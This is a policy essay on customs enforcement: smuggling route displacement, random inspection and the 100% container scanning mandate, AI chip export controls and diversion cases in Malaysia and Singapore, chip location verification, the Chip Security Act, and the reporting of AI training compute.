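The fastest observed changes took about a year. Fentanyl seizures in mail from China fell by 94 percent between fiscal 2018 and 2019, and the weight of cocaine seized at Antwerp fell by 64 percent between 2023 and 2024. Seizures at Rotterdam fell more slowly, and 2024 was their third year of decline in a row. In Central America, the shift south took most of a decade. These differences fit the earlier argument about how hard it is to switch methods, since splitting a load takes little preparation, while a new overland route needs transporters, storage and officials who will take bribes.

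An agency that reviews its targeting rules once a year could therefore be working from last year's smuggling routes.

Some violators kept using the old route in each of these cases. CBP still found four fentanyl shipments in mail from China in 2020, and authorities seized far more cocaine at Antwerp in 2025 than at any Dutch port. The route game also predicts this, because violators have no reason to keep leaving once the old route is no riskier than the alternatives. Antwerp may also keep its share because it handles so much legitimate trade from Latin America, which gives traffickers more containers to hide cocaine in.

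Estimating what fraction of violators switched routes would require detection rates for both routes, which aren't available in these cases. Combined seizures at Antwerp and Rotterdam were 100 tonnes lower in 2025 than in 2023. If customs found a fifth of the cocaine in both years, the amount arriving fell by about 500 tonnes a year. If smaller loads and better concealment had cut the detection rate from a fifth to a tenth, the amount arriving would have fallen by only about 170 tonnes.

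Agencies could learn more by introducing new controls at different ports on different dates, instead of everywhere at once as CBP did when it began enforcing its container filing rule. A rise in violations at the ports still waiting would then suggest displacement. But evaluators should not treat those ports as an ordinary comparison group. If ten smugglers move from a port with new controls to one without, the difference between the two ports grows by twenty, even though nobody has stopped smuggling.

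## Random inspection and scanning every container

An agency can inspect containers at random to estimate how many violations its targeting missed, which it needs to know to calculate its detection rate. Universal scanning aims to check every container. Neither method depends on declarations to choose which containers to check.

### Estimating what targeting missed

The simplest approach is to draw a random sample from the shipments that targeting would have released. The agency then scales up the result:

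missed violations ≈ shipments released × (violations in sample ÷ size of sample)

If 3,000 random checks at the imagined port found 14 violations, targeting would have missed about 466 violations among the 99,900 containers it released. An estimate from so few finds is very rough, as the earlier calculation for this port showed.

An agency that suspects one route can sample it more heavily, as long as it corrects for this when estimating total violations. Suppose 5,000 of the port's 100,000 containers travel on uncovered routes, and officers sample 1,500 of these and 1,500 of the rest. They find 30 violations on the uncovered routes and three elsewhere. Scaling up each group separately gives an estimate of 100 violations on uncovered routes and 190 on the others, or 290 in total. Pooling the two samples would give 1,100, because uncovered routes make up half of the sample but only 5% of the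 port's containers.

### Random sampling of US imports

CBP began measuring compliance with US trade law in 1995, using a weighted random sample of import transactions. In fiscal 2010, it found that 98.9 percent of imports had no material violation. CBP processed more than 28 million import entries that year, so if the percentage applies to entries, about 310,000 had a material violation.

According to CBP, the compliance rate fell to 96.7 percent in fiscal 2011, which means the violation rate tripled in a year. Compliance fell again in 2012, to 96.46 percent against a goal of 98 percent. CBP blamed importers who classified goods under the wrong tariff code, according to the Canadian Society of Customs Brokers' *CBP Reports Decline in Compliance, Supply Chain Security Measures*.

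Most of these violations probably cost the government little. CBP estimated that it failed to collect $342 million in duties in fiscal 2011, or 0.9 percent of the total, although 3.3 percent of imports had violations. An agency that counted only violations could therefore focus on errors that hardly matter.

These results are weak evidence about smuggling. A wrong tariff code is a false entry that an officer can often find by comparing the paperwork with the goods. The sample also comes from import transactions, so it leaves out undeclared goods. An agency could cover those by sampling the containers themselves, for example by choosing random positions on a ship as cranes unload it.

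The compliance figures also can't show how much better targeting is than random inspection, because that would require the hit rate of targeted inspections for the same violations in the same year. GAO found that CBP's scoring rules beat random inspection in 11 of 12 quarters, but that finding was about contraband, so it can't be compared with these figures.

### The 2007 scanning law

In August 2007, Congress passed a law barring any container loaded at a foreign port from entering the United States unless it was scanned before loading with both radiation detectors and imaging equipment. The deadline was July 2012. The law did not specify who should do the scanning or pay for it.

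The main fear behind the law was that terrorists would hide a nuclear weapon in a container, according to the freight news site FreightWaves. Supporters could point out that a scan in Long Beach may come too late, because a weapon could go off in the port before officers scanned it. Studies that GAO cited in 2009 estimated the cost of such an attack at between $58 billion and $1 trillion. Using both radiation detectors and X-ray machines also makes sense, because shielding that hides a weapon from a detector can show up in an X-ray image.

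Scanning everything also removes the need to guess which containers are dangerous. If CBP scores a container as low risk because its declaration omits a leg of the route, it still goes through the scanner. Customs officials in Honduras found the images useful for catching drugs as well.

### The Secure Freight Initiative

CBP and the US Energy Department tested the idea in a pilot programme called the Secure Freight Initiative, which began scanning in October 2007. GAO's 2009 audit gives the share of US-bound containers that the pilot ports imaged:

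| Port | US-bound containers, fiscal 2008 | Share imaged |
|---|---|---|
| Qasim, Pakistan | 29,191 | 86% |
| Puerto Cortes, Honduras | 188,438 | 78% |
| Southampton, UK | 20,687 | 56% |
| Busan, South Korea | 720,582 | 5% |
| Hong Kong | 894,080 | 3% |

At these rates, the five ports together would image about 13 percent of their US-bound containers in a year. The Busan figure covers only two months.

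Busan and Hong Kong barely tested universal scanning, so their low rates don't show that large ports are unable to scan more. Only one of Hong Kong's nine terminals and one of Busan's eight took part. Drivers at both ports could refuse to pass through the imaging equipment, because port officials worried about its radiation. CBP officers had already picked out most of the scanned containers as high risk.

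Both ports still insisted on these limits, which is evidence of what large ports will accept. Hong Kong left after 16 months, having seen no benefit to its security or the speed of its trade. Singapore withdrew before scanning anything, and Salalah in Oman postponed its start indefinitely. By February 2012, CBP had cut the programme from six ports to one, according to GAO.

The Heritage Foundation's *Scanning for Common Sense* (2008), written by opponents of the law, accepted that the pilot showed that scanning was feasible at low-volume ports such as Qasim. Even there, about one container in seven went unscanned. Extreme heat caused equipment problems at Qasim, and rain disabled a radiation scanner in Southampton, reducing scanning for two weeks.

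Some scans were also of little use. Trucks in Hong Kong drove through the scanners too fast for a clear picture, and CBP officers in Long Beach showed GAO an image that left out a third of the container. A port could therefore report a high scanning rate without knowing what was in many containers.

### Why transshipped containers are hard to scan

When a container arrives by truck, port staff can scan it at the gate, but a transshipped container may never pass through a gate. Staff have only a short time to reach it, and taking it to a scanner means extra moves across a busy terminal. British customs officials told GAO that they could not route such containers through Southampton's scanners.

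Port officials told GAO that transshipped cargo made up about 50 percent of US-bound containers in Hong Kong, 87 percent in Singapore and 99 percent in Salalah. In April 2009, CBP's acting head testified that no proven technology could scan transshipped containers. American researchers had built mobile radiation detectors to check containers in Salalah as they came off the ship, but because of the delay at Salalah, nobody had fully tested the detectors.

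Universal scanning was therefore weakest for containers whose declarations are likely to omit parts of the route. The Rotterdam container changed ships four times. Scanning it at its first port, in India, would have been easier, but that scan couldn't show what somebody later put in the container in Turkey.

### What it would cost

The US government had spent about $97 million on the pilots by June 2009, including $18 million on Salalah, which had not scanned any containers. CBP roughly estimated that scanning worldwide would cost $20 billion, based on 2,100 scanning lanes at $9.7 million each.

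That many lanes would have been idle most of the time. The 9.8 million containers that came to the United States in fiscal 2008 would have averaged about 13 per lane per day, or roughly an hour's work at GAO's figure of three to five minutes per container. Much of the cost comes from equipping hundreds of ports, including those that send few containers.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, reached a similar result in 2016. Its *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas* compares the costs of five options over ten years, in 2015 dollars. The costs for US ports exclude the $1.3 billion that CBP would spend anyway on imaging about 5 percent of containers.

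| Where containers are imaged | Share imaged | Ten-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| All 453 foreign ports | 100% | $22–32 billion |
| The 121 busiest foreign ports | 100%, after rerouting 3% | $12–22 billion |
| US ports | about 10% | $1–2 billion extra |
| All 74 US ports | 100% | $4–8 billion extra |
| The 32 busiest US ports | 100%, after rerouting 0.3% | $4–7 billion extra |

Leaving out 332 small foreign ports would save about $10 billion, although they load only 3 percent of the containers.

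Scanning abroad would cost between $80 and $220 per container. Importers could probably bear that, since $220 is less than half a percent of the value of a container holding $50,000 of garden furniture. The total cost is harder to justify by nuclear security alone. Suppose that scanning at the 121 busiest ports would reliably stop an attack. If the attack would cost $1 trillion, scanning is worth its price when the chance of an attack over the decade is at least 1 to 2 percent. If it would cost $58 billion, the chance has to be at least 21 to 38 percent. CBP officials considered an attack relatively unlikely, and terrorists could choose another way in.

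Based on CBO's figures, scanning in the United States is also a better choice than scanning abroad, unless the risk of a weapon going off in port justifies spending billions of dollars more. The cost of scanning abroad could roughly double if other countries demanded scans of American exports in return, a possibility the European Commission had raised by 2009.

### Consent, delay and the repeated waivers

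CBP can't order foreign ports to scan containers. It can only turn away unscanned ones, and doing that to every port that refused would stop much of America's trade. Britain withdrew its customs staff from the Southampton pilot after six months because the work kept them from looking for drugs. At one pilot port, the programme made the host government less willing to inspect containers that CBP had identified as high risk. The World Customs Organization's members unanimously opposed the law in June 2008 because they said it would delay trade.

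In January 2009, four international terminal operators offered to buy and run the scanners themselves and charge port users a fee. CBP rejected the plan because terminal operators make money by moving containers quickly, which gives them a reason not to look closely at the scan results. The plan also left out transshipped containers.

The law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security postpone the deadline by two years at a time, with no limit on renewals, if at least two of six conditions hold. The conditions include that scanning would significantly affect trade, that scanners give too many false alarms, and that scanners don't automatically flag suspicious cargo.

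Janet Napolitano, then the secretary, used this power in May 2012. She cited the effect on trade and the lack of space at foreign ports, according to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*. Her successor renewed the extension in 2014 and called full compliance "highly improbable, hugely expensive" in a letter quoted in The Loadstar's *US port capacity*. The 2016 letter was more positive. It committed the department to work towards the requirement, and the department also asked for ideas on how to meet it, according to The Maritime Executive's *The 100 Percent Solution*. The 2016 extension moved the deadline to 2018.

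The requirement was still in the U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers* in June 2025. If the department kept to the two-year cycle after 2018, its latest extension would have come up for renewal in July 2026. A 2018 law also requires the department to ask for proposals for better scanners at domestic ports at least every five years, and to judge the proposals partly on false alarms and delays.

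### How much the United States scans now

Nearly every container gets the required radiation scan on arrival; GAO put the share at 99 percent in 2012. Imaging is much less common, at about 4 percent of containers in fiscal 2011 and 5 percent in CBO's 2016 estimate.

CBP scanned a larger share of trucks than of sea containers, but very few cars. CBO's *Cost Estimate H.R. 5273, as passed by the House of Representatives* (2020) reports that CBP scanned 15 to 17 percent of commercial trucks and 1 to 2 percent of passenger vehicles at land crossings. The bill became law in January 2021 and requires a plan to scan all vehicles at those crossings, according to Defense Daily. CBP had more than 350 large scanners at land and sea ports in fiscal 2021, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Enforcement Efforts Saw Big Increase in FY 2021, CBP Says*.

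Imaging every container should reduce the cost per image. On CBO's figures, CBP would spend roughly $190 per container to image 5 percent of arrivals, but $40 to $70 per container to image all of them at US ports. The low end assumes more efficient procedures or new technology.

Software that reads the images could save more labour, but its value depends on the false-alarm rate. At the imagined port, software that flagged 90 percent of the containers with contraband and 1 percent of the clean ones would raise 1,445 alarms, 450 of them correct. If officers could still open only 100 containers and chose them at random from the flagged ones, they would find contraband in about 31, compared with the 40 that targeting alone found.

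To benefit fully from universal scanning, the port would have to open over fourteen times as many containers. If it opened fewer, officers would do best to combine the image with the declaration. In the earlier Bayes example, a container with a missing route leg had a 4.8 percent chance of holding contraband. An alarm from this software would raise that to about 82 percent, if the image and the score were independent.

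Better software would not solve the other problems, such as getting transshipped containers to the scanner and persuading foreign governments to take part.

### When a whole route is undeclared

CBP can use random inspection to estimate how many containers carry contraband on an undeclared route. Imaging a random 0.5 percent of the 12 million containers that arrive each year, or about 60,000, would cost about $11 million at $190 each. If 1 container in 200 carried contraband visible in the images, CBP would find about 300 cases and could estimate the total to within roughly 12 percent. But it would catch only 0.5 percent of violators. Scanning every container could catch most of them, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

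An image is also less informative without a declaration. CBP officers open a container if its contents look dangerous in the image or don't match the manifest. Without a manifest, they can still spot a suspiciously dense object, but if the image shows boxes, they can't tell that the shipment was supposed to be garden chairs.

Scanning containers abroad also requires some records, because officers have to know which containers are going to the United States. A terminal operator at one foreign port stopped giving CBP that information for about two months, which made it harder for CBP to tell which containers to scan. Scanning on arrival avoids this problem because every container unloaded from the ship would be scanned.

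Random inspection and scanning both require physical access to the cargo, so officers can do them only where containers pass a place they control, such as a crane, a gate or a border crossing. CBO warned that more container scanning could make other routes into the country more attractive, including private yachts, aircraft and tunnels. Even if CBP scanned every container, it could still miss smugglers who used those routes.

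## AI chip shipments and onward transfers

An X-ray image can reveal cocaine or a weapon, but it is much less useful for AI chips, which are legal goods. A server bound for a hospital in Kuala Lumpur looks the same as one bound for a blacklisted company in China, and only the buyer and the destination make the second shipment illegal. Officers who enforce chip export controls therefore depend on declarations even more than officers who look for drugs do.

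### What the exporter declares

The United States restricts exports of its most powerful AI chips, mainly to keep them out of China. The exporter's paperwork identifies the item, the buyer, the destination and the end user. The end user is the company that will run the chips, which may not be the buyer. Officials can check the chip's performance against the legal threshold and look up the companies on lists of restricted firms.

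These details describe the plan at the time of shipment. Suppose an American company sells 100 servers to a cloud company in Malaysia and declares everything correctly. A year later the cloud company sells 40 of them to a local dealer, who flies them to China.

US controls cover transfers within a foreign country and re-exports from one foreign country to another, so they apply to both later steps. The original declaration records neither step. The sale to the dealer crosses no border, so it produces no customs declaration and is uncovered traffic. The flight to China is a missing leg in the American record. Malaysia should receive an export declaration for the flight, but the dealer may make a false entry by calling the servers something else.

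A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop such diversion earlier. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to or within Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Sales to qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report them. The rule also restricts remote use of the chips by Chinese companies.

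A licence application lets officials question the buyer before the chips leave. But it covers only what the buyer plans to do, and the licensing officer can't see what the buyer does a year later. Smugglers could also move to a sixth country. The US government seems to have anticipated this, because the Commerce Secretary can designate more countries (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026).

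### Malaysia's notice requirement

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry issued a directive on exporting, transshipping or transiting advanced AI chips. Anyone planning to do so must notify the ministry at least 30 days ahead if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone may use the chips in a "restricted activity". The ministry then decides whether to grant a permit for the shipment.

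The directive copies much of its chip list from the US rules. The main measure is total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800. In the main category, chips that score below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres.

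The permit application must include a re-export licence from the country the chips came from and the manufacturer's export-control classification, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. These requirements are useful because they link the Malaysian leg of the shipment to the earlier American one, and because both documents come from someone other than the trader.

One weakness of the duty to notify is that it depends on whether the trader suspects a "restricted activity", which means work on weapons of mass destruction or dealings with those who do such work. Baker McKenzie questioned how closely the ministry would look at chips going to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI. Cautious traders will notify the ministry in doubtful cases, but a smuggler can stay silent and later claim to have suspected nothing, so the notices could come mostly from honest traders.

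Malaysian officials have described the control more broadly. Malaysia notified the World Trade Organization in July 2026 that exports of advanced AI chips are subject to non-automatic licensing (WTO, 2026), so the government can refuse an application. Customs officials have also said that re-exporting seized servers would have required a permit. If officials do require a permit for every advanced chip, the suspicion test leaves a much smaller gap.

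### The servers at Kuala Lumpur airport

On 5 June 2026 a customs enforcement team inspected a warehouse in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport and seized 72 servers containing advanced AI chips. They were worth an estimated 52.9 million ringgit, or about $13 million. Traders can store goods in a free trade zone and send them on without formally importing them.

The paperwork described the servers as "computer components". According to Malay Mail's *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (2026), the airport's customs director, Zulkifli Muhammad, said the servers were bound for another Asian country. He believed a syndicate had used Malaysia as a transit point to avoid restrictions.

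The main flaw in the data was a false entry about the goods. A leg of the route may also have been missing, if the country that first exported the servers recorded Malaysia as the destination. Zulkifli declined to say where the servers came from, where they were going or where the chips were made, according to CNA's *Malaysian customs foil US$13 million AI chip smuggling bid*.

He did not explain what led the team to the warehouse either. It could have been a tip, something odd in the declaration or a routine check. The seizure is therefore evidence that Malaysian customs can recognise AI servers when officers open the boxes, but not yet that targeting shipments based on their declarations works.

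The description alone would have been a poor guide. If 1 in 10,000 shipments in the zone contained undeclared AI servers, and all of those had a vague label such as "computer components", as did 1 in 20 honest shipments, a vague label would multiply the odds of smuggled servers by 20. Officers would still have to open about 500 vaguely labelled shipments to find one that contained them. In a separate case that month, the same customs office found vape cartridges, declared as computer spare parts, that it suspected of containing methamphetamine.

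On 15 October officers found another 30 servers in the same free trade zone, this time declared as "electronic components". The two loads were worth about the same, so each server in the second was worth more than twice as much as each in the first. Customs suspects the same network was behind both and has linked at least five cases to it, with combined seizures worth more than 100 million ringgit, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). The June and October loads alone add up to 102.4 million ringgit, so the other cases were probably small unless the total was well above 100 million.

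If the same network was involved both times, the June investigation may have helped officers find the October load, but customs has not said so. Customs called in a logistics company after each seizure, and says its account of the syndicate is based on preliminary investigations. The false descriptions are much better established, because officers could compare the paperwork with the servers.

### Singapore and Megaspeed

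Singapore's main public case began in February 2025, when its police and customs service started investigating several companies over possible false declarations about server purchases. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that became South-east Asia's largest buyer of chips from Nvidia, which designs most of the chips at issue. Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

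The route data are suspected of containing a false entry, and the wider concern is that they omit a leg to China. Neither has been established. Police and prosecutors found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations, citing the limited information they had received from the United States and elsewhere. Police gave her a stern warning for supplying inaccurate information about her role in the company. In November 2026 they were still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom had been in Singapore since the investigation began.

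The American investigation began separately. The US Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department have published an unusually detailed timeline:

- In 2024 Commerce noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion, and opened an investigation.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, US agents and Singaporean officers visited the company and interviewed its chief executive.
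- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The first clue is hard to classify because "monitoring" could mean trade data, intelligence or both. The next step is easier to classify because Nvidia's sales records come from a supplier rather than the company under investigation. The request for those records also covered indirect sales, which an export declaration would miss if it named only the first buyer. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) advises resellers to expect investigators to study their transactions through a supplier's records before contacting them.

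The visit was an end-use check, in which officials go to the buyer to see whether it has the goods and is using them as declared. The timeline does not include what the officials found, and the departments announced no charges against Megaspeed.

On 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed and six related or connected companies to the Entity List, its blacklist of firms that need a licence to receive US goods. It cited the "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Commerce did not say in the rule that diversion had occurred. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that owns one of the seven firms, says that firm never diverted restricted chips, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba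 subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*.

The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. During that time, another supplier that checked Megaspeed against the Entity List would have found no match.

### What Singapore will enforce

Singapore investigates only breaches of its own laws. K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, told parliament in April 2026 that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, though it expects companies to take them into account (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls*, 2026).

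Singapore can pursue a company that lies about its servers. If the paperwork is truthful but the shipment breaks an American rule, Singapore has no case unless the shipment also breaks Singaporean law. It can still help the United States, as it did with the end-use check at Megaspeed.

Cooperation also depends on what the United States shares. Asked about a US indictment of 19 March 2026, Shanmugam said that the United States had not approached Singapore with information about any Singaporean involvement. There may have been none to report. But if US authorities hold the evidence of a false declaration made in Singapore, Singaporean police can do little without it.

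### The US prosecutions

The March indictment concerned the diversion of AI technology to China. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports a US House committee's description of what appears to be the same case. Prosecutors charged three people that month with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China. The committee's account does not include the route or what first alerted investigators, so it does not show which kind of gap was involved. The committee also mentioned a November 2025 case in which the alleged route ran through Thailand and Malaysia.

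Between the start of the Trump administration and November 2026, the Justice Department charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations. These charges are accusations unless a defendant pleads guilty or is convicted.

If the accusations are right about the scale, the seizures in Kuala Lumpur were small. At the values Malaysian customs gave, $2 billion would buy between 5,000 and 11,000 servers, or at least 70 shipments the size of the one in June. If each shipment had a 5 percent chance of seizure, there would be only about a 3 percent chance of all 70 getting through. A smuggling scheme of that size would therefore need a very low detection rate, or profits high enough to absorb some losses.

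### How many chips smugglers have moved

Official figures cover parts of this trade and support only a rough lower estimate. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the office of US Senator Mike Rounds said that reports had identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. If those transactions were separate, they total at least $800 million.

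The table converts dollar values into chip counts using the prices per server implied by the two Malaysian seizures, about $180,000 and $400,000, and an assumed eight chips per server, which is a common design.

| Basis | Amount | Servers | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport, June and October 2026 | RM102.4 million | 102 | about 800 |
| Eight reported networks | $800 million or more | 2,000–4,400 | 16,000–36,000 |
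| Each billion dollars in the US charges | $1 billion | 2,500–5,600 | 20,000–44,000 |

The rows may overlap, so adding them could count some chips twice. Buyers in China also pay a premium for restricted chips, and if smugglers charged twice the customs value, the same money would represent half as many chips. But all three rows leave out undiscovered networks, so the true total could be far above 36,000 chips, and these figures give no upper limit.

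More seizures would not provide an estimate of how many servers are smuggled, because the detection rate is unknown. The 102 seized servers could be half of all those smuggled through Malaysia or 1 percent of them. Seizures at one airport also exclude servers that take another route or that a dealer resells within a country.

To set an upper limit on how many chips sold in a region were later smuggled out, investigators could subtract the number auditors count there from the number the manufacturer sold there. Some of the difference will be scrap, honest resale or bad records.

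Auditors can estimate the share of chips that are missing without checking every chip. If they drew 1,000 serial numbers at random from a manufacturer's sales to South-east Asia and could not locate 50 of the chips, between about 4 and 6.5 percent of all the chips in those sales would be missing. Estimating this share is much easier than estimating how much cocaine customs missed, because a chip manufacturer keeps a list of what it made.

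Auditors could try this at Megaspeed, which has hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its chips. If the $4.6 billion of hardware was all servers, there would be between 11,500 and 25,600 of them at the Malaysian values. Suppose the auditors picked 300 at random and found every one. By the rule of three, they could say that less than 1 percent were missing. But 1 percent would be 115 to 256 servers, which is more than Malaysia seized in June and October together. The count would be more convincing if the serial numbers came from Nvidia's sales records instead of Megaspeed's own.

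### How location verification works

Location verification is a technical check of roughly where a chip is. It could reveal an onward transfer that no one declared. One method relies on the fact that signals take time to travel. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away it can be:

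maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows for at most 100 km of distance. Suppose a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, in 8 milliseconds. The chip must be within 800 km of the server. Even if the signal had travelled by radio, which is about 1.5 times as fast, the limit would be 1,200 km. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not in China.

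A slow answer is much less informative than a fast one, because a delay of 60 milliseconds could mean that the chip is in Beijing, or in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest answer helps, since congestion varies. Using several trusted servers in different places also narrows down where the chip could be.

The method is too coarse to tell which side of some borders a server is on. The Malaysian state of Johor is across a narrow strait from Singapore, and a few tens of kilometres change the delay by less than a millisecond, which ordinary network delays can hide. So the check could show that a server had not gone to China, but it might not detect one that was supposed to be in Singapore and ended up in Malaysia. Malaysia has investigated a case of that kind, according to CNA.

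A chip also has to be online to respond. Some honest owners keep their chips on isolated networks, and any chip can be in storage or under repair. Suppose a manufacturer has exported 100,000 chips, smugglers have diverted 500 of them, and all 500 have stopped responding. If 2 percent of the other chips are also unresponsive, there are 2,490 unresponsive chips, and 20 percent of them are diverted. An inspector who checks one of these is 40 times as likely to find a diverted chip as one who picks from all the exported chips at random. If 20 percent of the other chips are unresponsive, inspectors have about 20,400 chips to look for, and 2.5 percent of them are diverted.

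As with a missing container status message, the agency should record a silent chip's location as unknown and follow up some of the cases.

The check depends on the security of the chip's hardware as much as on the accuracy of the timing. The signature shows that the chip itself answered only if the key is secret. If someone copied the key out of the chip, a timely answer would show the location of the copy rather than the chip.

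### Arguments over tracking chips

In the US Congress, supporters of location checks want to know which country each exported chip ends up in. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, argues that China's AI industry relies heavily on American technology and illegal purchases. On this view, checking a chip's location after the sale fills the gap left by export paperwork.

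In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the requirements, told MIT Technology Review that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

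Nvidia's later actions fit Foster's account better than the association's. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the software can track where processors are for US government audits. This shows that some form of tracking is practical for willing customers with networked data centres. It is weaker evidence that tracking would work on a smuggler's customers, who have strong reasons not to cooperate.

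There are also privacy and security objections. Location records would show a government, and perhaps the manufacturer, where a company keeps its computing capacity and how much it has there. Foreign buyers may not want to share that information with the United States. Any function that answers outside messages also gives attackers something to probe, and customers may fear that someone could use the same channel to read their data or switch the chip off.

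These objections are more serious for some designs than for others. A timing check needs a signed answer to a random number, but not access to the customer's files, GPS coordinates or a way to disable the chip. Software that constantly reports on a whole data centre reveals much more. I think a narrow check by an independent body would answer most of the privacy objection, though buyers would have to trust that the chip contains nothing else.

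Physical inspection avoids the technical problems and can be cheap if the auditors have a list of serial numbers. If a fifth of the chips at a site are missing, checking 20 random serial numbers gives a 99 percent chance of noticing that some are gone. But the visits should be hard to predict. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so an owner might prepare for them. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, compares this unfavourably with nuclear inspections.

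### Where the Chip Security Act stands

The Chip Security Act would require such checks for exported advanced chips. Senators introduced their version on 8 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the House version a week later, with Foster and Moolenaar among the sponsors.

On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 to send a rewritten version of the bill to the full House, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, a copy of the congressional record of actions. The bill still had to pass the House and the Senate and be signed by the president, although some summaries give the impression that Congress passed it that month. The Senate has passed a different measure with a similar name, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the fines that their information leads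 to.

In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passing. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December. Eastland attributes this to people familiar with the talks. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, but this year's had not yet passed, so the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

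The committee's version would let the Commerce Department choose between requiring location signals from the chip, on-site audits or, according to Newsroom America, statements from the companies themselves. The law's usefulness would depend largely on which method the department chose. A company's statement that its chips are where they should be is another declaration, whereas signals and audits provide evidence that the buyer does not fully control.

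The bill would also require chip manufacturers to report credible information about diversion. These reports could be valuable whichever method Commerce chooses, because manufacturers hear from distributors, repair staff and customers long before an official visits. The reports would be less useful for chips that have changed hands several times, since the manufacturer may never deal with the last owner.

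The committee's text would give Commerce up to a year after the bill becomes law to require location checks. They would apply to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country after that. Chips already abroad would need them only when their owners moved or sold the chips again, and an owner who did so secretly probably wouldn't add a location check first.

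## Declaring computing use and model-weight transfers

Location verification can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not who is using it or what for. A company in China can rent the chip over the internet, train a model on it and download the finished model to China, while every export record for the chip stays accurate. An agency needs declarations of computing use to notice this.

Few governments require declarations of computing use or model-weight transfers. The table separates the rules in force in early December 2026 from the proposals. It measures computing in operations, which are single additions or multiplications.

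| Measure | Status | What companies declare | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | In force | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Models that nobody offers in the EU |
| California's frontier AI law | In force | Safety plans and serious incidents | Individual training runs, chips |
| US remote-access rule | In force since 19 November 2026 | Licence applications, records of customer checks | Customers from most countries |
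| US quarterly reports | Proposed in 2024, never in force | Runs above 10²⁶ operations, very large clusters of chips | Foreign developers, smaller clusters |
| Malaysian data-centre law | Bill expected in 2027 | Chip imports, electricity use | Chips outside US export controls |
| Chip registries | Proposed by researchers | Where each advanced chip is | What the chips are computing |

### Reporting large training runs

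The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is as capable as the most advanced ones if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *Article 52* of the Act, which the Commission publishes online, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model does not belong in the category, and the Commission can add a model that nobody has reported. The threshold is under review, according to the Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

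The threshold applies to all the computing that went into a model, so a run on rented foreign chips or at five separate sites counts in full. But the data at each site covers only that site's part of the run, so the Commission relies on the developer to add up the parts.

The Act also doesn't cover models that companies don't offer in the EU. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models for research and prototyping that have not yet reached the market. A developer may therefore give no notification of a very large training run until it decides to sell the model.

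California's law, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the largest must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. New York has passed a similar law. California doesn't require developers to list their training runs or the chips they used, so an agency would find little in the state's records to match against chip sales.

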